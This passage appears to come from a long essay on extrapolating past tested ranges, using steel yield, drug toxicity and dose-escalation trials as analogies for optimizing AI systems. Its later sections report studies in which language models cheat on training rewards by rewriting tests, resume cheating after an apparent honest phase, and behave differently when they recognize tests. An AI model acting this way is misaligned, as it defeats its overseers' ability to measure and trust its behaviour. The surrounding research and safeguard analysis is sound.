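A steel rod, like a spring, stretches in proportion to the force on it (Hooke's law), but only up to its elastic limit. Ordinary structural steel has a stiffness of about 200,000 megapascals, so a one-metre rod under a stress of 200 megapascals stretches by 1 mm. At around 250 megapascals the steel yields and no longer returns to its original length. Hooke's law gives a stretch of 2.5 mm at 500 megapascals, but by then a typical rod has stretched many times further or snapped.

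Measurements below 250 megapascals, however precise, do not show where the limit is. Engineers know the limit because they have pulled other rods of the same steel until the rods broke. The range over which a mechanism works therefore needs its own evidence, which usually comes from tests beyond that range. McCormick uses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's term "nomological machine" for an arrangement of stable parts that, in a stable enough environment, keeps producing the same regularity. If strong pressure deforms the parts or their arrangement, the regularity can end.

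An account of a mechanism may also be correct at every dose but incomplete. The liver turns most paracetamol into harmless compounds and a small share into a toxic one. Glutathione, a substance stored in the liver, neutralizes the toxic compound. At normal doses the liver has enough glutathione to prevent almost all damage. After a large overdose it uses up glutathione faster than it can make it, and the toxic compound destroys liver cells. A pharmacologist could fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain without knowing about this damage. Experiments in the 1970s that gave mice toxic doses revealed the sequence.

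World B has the same shape, with no effect up to a threshold and serious harm after it. No method guarantees that a model includes every such effect, but thresholds often arise where a process depends on something limited, such as a store of glutathione or the top speed of an enzyme. The school could ask what an extra 10 hours a week would use up. Those hours would come from sleep, other study or free time, so a model that leaves out all three is probably missing something at 20 hours.

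### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolating from knowledge of a mechanism raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. We need to know that the mechanism works the same way outside the range, but if we have to study it there to find out, we no longer need to extrapolate. *Across the Boundaries* (2008) mainly concerns extrapolation from animals to humans, but the same problem applies to the school.

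Steel replies that once researchers have worked out the mechanism in the case they can study, they need to compare it with the case of interest only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. If they compare a late stage, they can often skip the earlier ones, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that grows on peanuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In both animals the liver turns it into a reactive compound that binds to DNA, but mice have an enzyme that disposes of this compound very efficiently. Researchers can work out which animal is the better guide to humans without exposing people to aflatoxin, by examining how human livers handle the compound and how much of it binds to DNA. On that comparison, humans are more like rats.

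The reply breaks the circle, because partial knowledge of the target can justify a conclusion about the rest of it. The school could use the same approach. It doesn't know how students who practise for 20 hours perform in the exam, but it might find out how tired they are by looking at music schools where such hours are normal. If those students show no fatigue, world B's explanation for a loss no longer holds.

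The shortcut works only if every important route to the outcome passes through the stage being compared. Two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, show what can happen when this condition fails. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed the drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomized patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Of 755 patients given either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The drugs had the predicted effect at the stage doctors had measured, but caused deaths by another route.

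Students at a music school who are not tired could likewise have sore wrists or no time for other subjects. Steel's method works best where decades of research have mapped the possible causal routes, as with how the liver processes poisons. It works less well for a new programme, and even less well for a new kind of machine.

### Mechanisms inside a trained AI system

A neural network is easier to study than a school in one respect, because its developers have a complete record of its parts. World B could be a tiny network. An artificial neuron of a common type could compute max(0, x − 12), and a connection with a weight of −4 could pass the result to the output. For inputs up to 12 the neuron stays at zero, and no test in that range would reveal it. Anyone who read the weights would see both the threshold and the −4, and so would find the causal arrow that the trials cannot detect.

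Large models have billions or even trillions of weights, so nobody can read them like this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn the weights into an account people can understand. For best-of-n, the most useful account would be of the scorer. Engineers would need to know which features of an answer raise its score, and whether any of them can keep rising while the answer gets worse. They would have to confirm this by changing the features inside the network and observing the score, much as the sleep laboratory changes fatigue directly. They would also need reason to think that no other feature becomes the main influence on the score among the highest-scoring answers.

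If engineers train the language model against the score instead of using the score to choose among its answers, they face a version of Lucas's problem. Training changes the weights, so an account of the model's mechanisms that was correct before training may be wrong afterwards.

Researchers disagreed in late 2026 about how close they were to such accounts. The most optimistic case comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately), about 7% had two related functions, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of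 neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and criteria, so comparing them overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount, but the change is large. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe.

Whether these descriptions extrapolate depends on which inputs they come from. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would still be accurate on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has never encountered. The reply cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is an impressive result for typical text, but an average over typical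 text can hide a part that is crucial in rare cases, just as an average over students with 10 hours or less hides fatigue. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If researchers describe neurons by the text that activates them, a neuron that never activates in the sample, like the one in world B, gets no useful description.

The plausibility of an explanation is also weak evidence that it is right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The salmon's brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. They point out that several popular interpretability methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights,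 which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as an estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could identify a single explanation at all, which is the school's problem applied to the mechanism.

Studies that trace whole computations through a model cover selected cases. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one such set of cases as a biased sample, shaped by the limits of the tools, though the researchers tested their findings in follow-up experiments.

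Two leading laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking the models into interpretable components, but it now puts more weight on work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something important.

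Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in text and another to reconstruct the state from the description. This training rewards descriptions for carrying the information needed for reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the method to find signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output, and checked these findings with independent methods.

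Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These monitors show what a model is computing in a situation that has already come up, so they could help engineers notice a regime change soon after it begins. To forecast a regime change before anyone applies the stronger optimization, engineers would need to know about the parts of the network that have not yet become active.

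## Gathering data further out in steps

If the school trusts no assumption enough to act on it, it has to extend the range of its data, which it can do in steps. It picks a slightly higher number of hours, writes down the average gain it expects, puts a small group of students on those hours and compares the result with the prediction. If the two agree, it takes another step. If they don't, it stops and goes back to the last number of hours that worked. A backtest makes the same kind of comparison using existing data, so it covers only hours that somebody has already tried.

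Suppose the average gain changes by at most 3 points per hour (L = 3), and the school adds one hour at a time, with 25 students at each step. Then no step can lower the average gain by more than 3 points.

| Weekly hours | Lowest possible average, given the last result | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The straight line predicts a gain of 13 points at 13 hours. With 25 students the standard error is 0.2 points, so in world B the shortfall of 4 points is 20 standard errors, and the school can't miss it. Those students still gain 9 points on average, only 1 less than in the tested programme. Testing a single student at 20 hours would also have settled the question, but that student would have lost about 12 points. By increasing the hours in steps, the school also learns that 12 hours is better than 10, which it would not have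 learned by going straight to 20.

In world A, each good result makes the next step safer. Once the school has measured 13 points at 13 hours, it knows that 14 hours can't produce fewer than 10 points.

### How large a step

An algorithm called SafeOpt turns this reasoning into a rule for the size of each step. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe it, the user supplies a Lipschitz constant, at least one input known to be safe, and a threshold h below which the outcome must not fall. An untested input x counts as safe if some tested input x′ satisfies

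(lower limit of the outcome at x′) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose the school will not accept an average gain below 5 points. Ignoring noise, the first step can go (10 − 5)/3 hours beyond 10, to about 11.7 hours, and the second can go to 13.9. In world A the average gain keeps rising, so the steps get longer and the fourth can reach 20 hours. In world B the average gain at 13.9 hours is only 6.3 points, so the third step can go only to 14.3 hours. The average gain there is exactly 5 points, so the school cannot take a fourth step.

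The threshold has to leave some room for loss, because smoothness alone never guarantees the 10 points that the school already has.

The rule also depends on L being right. With L = 1, the first step could go straight to 15 hours, where world B gives 3 points. A very large L avoids this mistake but makes the steps tiny. With L = 50, the school could add only six minutes a week. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes this problem with SafeOpt, noting that the worst-case L is usually too large to allow any expansion.

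Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune controllers, robots and electrical stimulation of the brain. But Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of set the lower limits by rules of thumb, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The proper limits require a bound on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, and people can rarely derive one from what they know about a real system. Fiedler and colleagues' own variant uses L instead, and it did better in their experiments on several types of function.

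Even when SafeOpt works correctly, it finds only the best input it can reach safely. If exam results fell below 5 points at 15 hours and recovered to 30 at 25 hours, the school would never discover the recovery.

### Jumps, delays and lasting harm

Small steps limit the loss only if the slope is bounded. Suppose that above 12.5 hours, practice runs past the last bus home and the average gain immediately drops by 15 points. Going from 12 to 13 hours would then lower the average gain by nearly 15 points, and so would going from 12.4 to 12.6. Keeping the group small still helps, because the loss affects only 25 students instead of the whole school.

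Each step's effects also have to appear before the next step is taken. Suppose world B is true but fatigue affects results only after 12 weeks, while the school adds an hour every 4 weeks. When the loss from 13 hours appears, the students are already at 16 hours, where the average gain is zero. In general, the number of further steps taken before a step's effects appear is the delay divided by the time between steps.

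Going back to the last good value helps only if the harm is reversible. In 1993 researchers gave the antiviral drug fialuridine to 15 patients with hepatitis B. They stopped the drug as soon as the first patient developed liver failure, in the thirteenth week, but other patients kept getting worse. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how drug developers scale doses between species, reports five deaths and two liver transplants. Animal studies had shown no sign of the danger, because the drug reaches human mitochondria through a transporter that the animals lacked.

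Finally, the outcome measure must remain valid further out. If the most exhausted students stay home on exam day, the average score of those who sit the exam will look fine at 13 hours. The school would have to count the absences as well.

### First-in-human drug trials

Drug developers have the most experience with stepwise extension, because every new drug needs a first human dose. They traditionally set this dose by finding the highest dose that caused no observable harm in a suitable animal, converting it to a human equivalent and dividing by a safety factor.

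On 13 March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, the dose was 500 times lower than the one that had caused no observable harm in monkeys. Within 90 minutes all six had a violent inflammatory reaction, and multiple organ failure followed. All survived, though *Living in LALA land?* reports that some had permanent injuries.

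A calculation shows how such a large safety factor can fail. At concentration C, a drug fills a share C/(C + K) of its receptors, where K is the concentration that fills half of them. Suppose the harmless dose in animals gives a concentration of 4,500K, which fills practically every receptor. Dividing that by 500 gives 9K, which still fills 90%. If filling the receptors is harmless in the animal but dangerous in humans, the factor of 500 offers hardly any protection.

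Something like this seems to have happened. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the disaster to a difference between humans and monkeys in which T cells carry CD28, the receptor that TGN1412 binds. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers probably underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors. On either account, the first human dose was an extrapolation from one causal system to another, however small it looked. The monkeys had given a faint warning by releasing low levels of the inflammatory signalling molecules involved. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists this warning among the lessons, along with insufficient testing on human cells.

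The British government asked a panel under the immunologist Gordon Duff to investigate. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reported the panel's 22 recommendations. One was to give the first dose of such a drug to one person and then wait for reactions. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* had described this recommendation when the interim report came out. The London clinic had dosed its volunteers about ten minutes apart. Waiting after the first dose would have spared the other five men, but it would not have made the first man's reaction any milder.

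Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), developers should estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, using data from human cells and receptor binding as well as animals. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. Developers then apply safety factors to lower the dose further if, for example, the drug is novel or its effects last a long time.

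The trial's protocol sets in advance a maximum exposure and the largest dose increase allowed from one group to the next. Increases should be smaller where the response rises steeply with dose, or where the concentration in the blood rises faster than the dose, as it does with phenytoin. In each group, one person receives the drug first, sometimes alongside another who receives a placebo. Before each increase, the researchers review the data from all earlier groups, because a reaction may appear on day 7 when the rules required only 48 hours of observation. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group. The researchers may not repeat a dose that triggered a stopping rule during escalation.

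These rules partly address each of the school's four problems, but they can't remove them. FDAnews' *EMA Takes Risk-Management Approach to Initial Human Trials in Revised Guidelines* reported that the agency was revising its guideline after a death in a French trial in 2016. In that trial, volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and ten daily doses of up to 20 mg, without serious harm. The next group took 50 mg a day. On the fifth day one man fell ill, and he later died. Others in the group suffered brain injuries. The harm depended on repeated doses at a level nobody had taken repeatedly before, and there was no sign of it at 20 mg.

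### Stronger optimizers and stronger models

AI developers can use the same procedure by testing an objective with progressively stronger optimizers before they deploy it. Best-of-n is the most favourable case because it can multiply the failure rate of a single draw by at most n. Likewise, doubling n can at most double the failure rate.

If engineers inspect 600 picks at one level and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 0.5%, and therefore below 1% after the next doubling. Going from single draws to best-of-1,024 takes ten doublings, so they would inspect 6,000 answers in total. To get the same assurance about best-of-1,024 from single draws alone, they would have to inspect about 307,000. The 95% applies to each step separately. For 95% confidence in all ten steps together, they would need about 10,600 answers. This requires no assumption about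 how scores relate to quality, but the prompts must keep coming from the same source and the inspectors must be able to recognize failures.

This limit does not apply when engineers train a model further or replace it with a larger one. After either change, the usual answer can be one that the old model would practically never have produced.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave an early demonstration in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained neural networks on nine flawed proxies for the true reward, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and varied the networks' size by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks typically scored higher on the proxy, but for five of the nine proxies the true reward fell. For four of those five, it fell sharply at some critical size.

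In one traffic simulation, the network controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road and never let them merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway moved faster, but it made the average commute much longer because some cars never arrived.

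Pan and colleagues concluded that extending visible trends is not enough to catch all such failures. Their results support this, but also show that stepwise testing can work, because anyone who measured the true reward at each size would have seen the drop as soon as it happened. Catching failures is harder when nobody can measure the true reward. For that case, they tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks, so none was reliable.

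Language models also show abrupt changes during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed models that could obtain their training reward by cheating. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off in two of the models and dropped in two others. Monitoring the true reward therefore helps engineers notice the change but not predict it.

A clean result can even come between two bad ones. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers trained two models on programming problems where cheating was possible. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they made honest attempts, which also often failed because the problems were hard. They then returned to cheating and succeeded. All five repetitions with each model showed this pattern. An engineer who checked at step 20 would have seen a model that had apparently given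 up cheating, but the model seems to have learned from its honest attempts what a successful cheat had to look like.

Behaviour can also change without any further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play a series of games while keeping a record of the earlier ones. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. A one-game test would have missed much of this behaviour.

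What engineers can infer about the next level from a clean result depends on why the result was clean. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that apparently safe behaviour sometimes reflects a misunderstanding of the task. A stronger model may understand the task, in which case the misunderstanding would no longer prevent unsafe behaviour. Engineers can check for this by telling the model to exploit the flaw in the task. If it can't, its good behaviour is weak evidence about a successor that can. If it can but doesn't do so unprompted, the clean result is stronger evidence, though training could still change the model's behaviour.

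### When a model recognizes the test

Stepwise testing assumes that the small group at each step experiences what everyone else will experience later. Students at 13 hours practise for 13 hours whether or not they know about the trial, but an AI model may recognize a test from details such as an artificial scenario or invented names, and behave differently. The test then shows how the model behaves in situations it identifies as tests, while users will encounter it in situations it identifies as real. If the model can distinguish every test from real use, this is a structural violation of positivity, and running more tests of the same kind will not fix it, just as adding students at 10 hours does not show the effect of longer practice.

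The direction of the error is hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made the safe choice less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Engineers therefore can't correct for test recognition with a fixed margin, because the size and even the sign of the gap may depend on what the model believes the test is measuring.

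They also can't easily measure how well a model recognizes tests, because of a version of the extrapolator's circle. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that confirming any such measure requires data from deployment, which developers don't have before a release.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers take anonymized conversations from a recent deployment, keep the opening of each and have the new model continue it. This covers the kinds of requests that people really make. But those people were talking to an older model and may ask more of a stronger one, so the test covers past use better than future use.

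First releasing the model to a small share of users avoids this problem because the conditions are real. The drawback, as with giving the first dose to one person, is that any failure affects a real person. Developers can reasonably accept that for failures that show quickly and can be undone. For a failure that does lasting damage the first time it occurs, even a very small release may be too large a step.

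## Keeping the optimizer where the data are

The school can also avoid the extremes by changing its question or its programme so that it needs no results from untested hours. Statisticians do this when they restrict an analysis to the people or doses that their data cover. AI developers do it when they limit how far an optimizer can move a system away from behaviour they have observed. The school then doesn't need to know whether A or B is true, but it gives up the extra points it would have gained if A were true.

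### Changing the question

The simplest method is trimming, which drops people for whom the data contain no comparison. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) gives an example from cancer research. Patients with stage I breast cancer never receive a particular chemotherapy, so clinicians leave them out and study patients in stages II to IV. They then estimate the drug's average effect among patients who might receive it, rather than among all patients.

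In less clear-cut cases, researchers use the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out which subsample allows the most precise estimate. For many kinds of data, dropping everyone whose estimated score is below 0.1 or above 0.9 comes close to that precision.

Their title acknowledges the main objection, which is that such estimates may not represent the population that policymakers care about (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018). The objection is weak in the cancer example, because nobody proposes to give the drug to stage I patients. It is much stronger when the decision concerns the people the analysis leaves out. For example, the school would have no students left if it dropped every student for whom 20 hours was impossible in the trials.

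*A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) defends estimating the effect for a smaller population on the ground that the estimate is more trustworthy. It adds that researchers often depart from the full population anyway, for example when they match treated with untreated people and discard those without a match. That seems reasonable as long as they report whom the estimate describes, but the estimate can mislead if someone applies it to everyone. In a simulation in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, the researchers followed common practice by trying five trimming cutoffs and keeping the one with the shortest confidence interval. As overlap shrank, that interval drifted away from the average effect in the whole sample. The interval's length does not reveal this drift because it reflects only the noise in the trimmed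 estimate.

Trimming can also remove most of the data. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that many small differences between treated and untreated people can add up to a large one. Suppose half the people receive a treatment, and the two groups differ by a quarter of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed characteristics. Trimming to treatment probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps 99% of the people if there are 10 characteristics, 34% if there are 100, and 2% if there are 400.

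Another option is to keep all the people and change the policy. Suppose the school wants to add five hours to each student's current amount, and current hours are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Half the students would end up above 10 hours. Koo and colleagues describe a common remedy, which shifts a person's treatment only if the new value has support and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A gentler version moves those students to the nearest supported value, here 10 hours.

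| Programme | Average improvement in A | Average improvement in B |
|---|---|---|
| Five more hours for everyone | 5 | 3.2 |
| Five more hours only if the total stays within 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Five more hours, up to a maximum of 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The trials can establish the last two rows but not the first. In world B, the capped programme even does better than the full one.

Koo and colleagues object that this too changes the question, since the estimate now describes a different policy. How much that matters depends on whether anyone could carry out the revised policy. The school can easily cap practice at 10 hours, so the revised question is useful. But a regulator who wants to reduce pesticide use can hardly limit the reduction to women whose new exposures would resemble someone else's.

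Bao and Schomaker extend the idea to a whole dose-response curve. For each dose, their feasible curve gives the average outcome if everyone who can realistically reach that dose receives it and everyone else receives the nearest dose they can reach. In the trial of efavirenz, a child who breaks the drug down too quickly to reach 6 mg per litre would be assigned the closest concentration they can reach. A trimmed curve would average only over the children who can reach 6 mg per litre.

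The students who choose their own hours show how the curves differ. Beginners, 60% of the total, typically practise 1 to 5 hours, and advanced students 5 to 9. Suppose each hour adds one point for both groups. At a target of 7 hours, the trimmed curve gives 7 points but describes only advanced students. The feasible curve gives 5.8 points for all students, because beginners are assigned only 5 hours. At a target of 20 hours, the trimmed curve is undefined, while the feasible curve gives 6.6 points, as it would at 100. The feasible curve is flat above 9 hours only because the rule never assigns anyone more than that, so someone who mistook it for an ordinary dose-response curve would be falsely reassured about longer hours.

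### Quantilizers

These methods need data on which treatments occur and how they turn out. An AI system may have too many possible actions for anyone to check each one, so its developers need a limit that doesn't require a list of safe actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. As MIRI describes it, the quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches an optimizer that takes the highest-scoring action the base distribution can produce.

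Its guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base. The quantilizer spreads its whole probability over a share q of the base, so an action in the top fraction has probability p(a)/q and any other action has zero. (An action on the boundary may fall in between.) Its probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

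Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. If a disaster costs 1 and anything else costs 0, a base that causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions has an expected cost of 0.001. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1, or one disaster in 10 decisions. It reaches that limit if every disaster ranks in the top 1% of actions, because disasters then make up a tenth of that group. An ordinary maximizer would cause a disaster every time if a disaster had the highest score.

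A quantilizer enforces positivity by design, because it never takes an action that the base could not produce. Like best-of-n, it also limits how much more frequent any action can become. The guarantee holds for every possible cost, so it doesn't require knowing what happens at the extremes. No other rule with the same limit on every action achieves a higher average proxy score, because a quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions the most probability allowed, p(a)/q, until the total reaches 1.

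But how much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base. The school's drafting program produces timetables spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would pick from those with 15 to 20 hours, and students in world B would lose 4.5 points on average. With a base of 0 to 10 hours, it would pick between 7.5 and 10, and students would gain 8.75 points on average in both worlds. The school could do better by choosing 10 hours, since it has measured the result there. Quantilizing is worth the smaller gain when the base contains too many actions to check and a few of them may be harmful in ways the proxy misses.

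A smaller q raises the proxy score but also the possible cost. Suppose the base's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost is in the same units. The quantilizer then guarantees a net result of at least

1 − q/2 − 0.001/q.

That is 0.499 for q = 1 and 0.895 for q = 0.01, with a maximum of about 0.955 at q = 0.045. To find the best q, developers need the base cost of 0.001, which they have to estimate from experience with the base.

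MIRI's account also lists two weaknesses of quantilizers, one of which is that the added risk compounds over repeated decisions. Suppose a harm requires two particular actions in a row, and the base takes each with probability one in 1,000, so it causes the harm once in a million tries. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 at each step may take each action with probability 0.1, and so cause the harm once in 100 tries, 10,000 times as often as the base. If it treats the two steps as a single decision, the factor falls to 100, but it can improve less at each step.

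The other weakness appears when ordinary actions carry large hidden benefits and harms that cancel out. If half the base's actions had a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, the base would look harmless on average, yet the top 10% by proxy might all be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee is useful only if the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit. If the hidden part has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure maximization offers a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

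Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, by training networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks, but only the hopping robot's quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. In these tests, most of the benefit came from staying close to the demonstrations.

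### Penalties for moving away

Developers who train language models against a reward model usually rely on a softer limit. They maximize

(average proxy score) − β · KL,

where KL is the divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets the price of moving away. If the new model gives answer a with probability P(a) and the reference gives it with probability p(a), the divergence is

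KL = Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/p(a)).

This limits the average logarithm of the ratio P(a)/p(a), whereas a quantilizer limits the ratio itself for every action. The difference matters for rare answers. Suppose the reference gives some answer once in a trillion tries, and the new model gives it 1% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The answer is now ten billion times more frequent, yet the divergence is only 0.22. Best-of-2 has nearly the same divergence, 0.19, but can at most double an answer's frequency.

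Kwa and colleagues prove that this gap can make the penalty ineffective when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if the share of the reference's answers with an error above t is 1/t³, training could raise the combined probability of those answers to 10/t. Since each has an error of at least t, they would add at least 10 to the average error, whatever t is. But the divergence falls from about 0.15 at t = 1,000 to 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the model stays almost identical to the reference. If the share with an error above t were e^−t instead, raising their combined probability to 10/t at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of nearly 10.

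In the heavy-tailed case, the developers lose only the benefit of training, as long as the true reward itself has light tails. A model that hardly differs from the reference then earns about the same true reward. If some rare answers are catastrophic enough to give the true reward a heavy tail, keeping the divergence tiny does not protect against them.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that an open reward model scores extremely highly. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.03 in average score. They therefore found no way to raise the score a lot with little divergence, though they searched only a tiny part of the possible strings. A penalty on divergence can be enough when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, so they attribute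 the declines that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

An upper limit on the proxy score prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce another flaw. If developers restrict the profits and losses in a trading agent's score to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

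Distance from the reference model is also an unreliable guide to risk in general. Wahi points out that a small change can make a model use an exploit more often when the reference model already produces it, while a large change may lead to answers that the scorer judges correctly. Capping edits to a model's instructions limits risk even less, because one new line can change behaviour a great deal. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

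### Stopping early

Developers can also let the optimizer run freely and stop it before the true reward begins to fall, but it is hard to know when to stop without measuring the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and all the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. At first the optimizer can move straight in the proxy reward's direction, and the true reward also rises, provided its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. Eventually the point reaches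 a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may reduce the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its movement is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. The true reward is certain to rise while φ + θ is below 90°. Since the proxy rises in proportion to cos φ, this condition is the same as

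(proxy gain per unit of movement) > sin θ × (gain when moving straight along the proxy).

The rule is to stop as soon as the inequality fails. With θ = 30°, that happens when the proxy's gain drops below half its full rate. With θ = 10°, the optimizer can continue until the gain falls to 17% of the full rate, but with θ = 60° it has to stop at 87%.

The developers can observe everything in this rule except θ, which plays the same role as L in the smoothness intervals. Data from weakly optimized policies give no useful upper bound on θ, because the true reward may differ from the proxy in states that those policies never visit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but the experts would have to judge those unvisited states too. Overestimating θ only makes the optimizer stop sooner than necessary, while underestimating it can, in the worst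 case, lead to a result as bad as with no stopping rule at all.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. Under full optimization, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller for small θ. In the other 81% of cases, the true reward never dropped below its peak, so stopping early could only reduce it.

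Maier and colleagues (2025) argue for a principled limit on optimization but leave open what the limit should be. It could be a quantilizer's q, a penalty's β or a stopping angle θ, but developers cannot set any of these properly from the proxy alone. They would need to know, respectively, the expected harm under the base distribution, the tail of the errors, or the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Early stopping is also very cautious. It halts optimization as soon as going further would lower even one of the true rewards that θ allows, although most of them would still be rising.

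### Deciding when restriction has a cost

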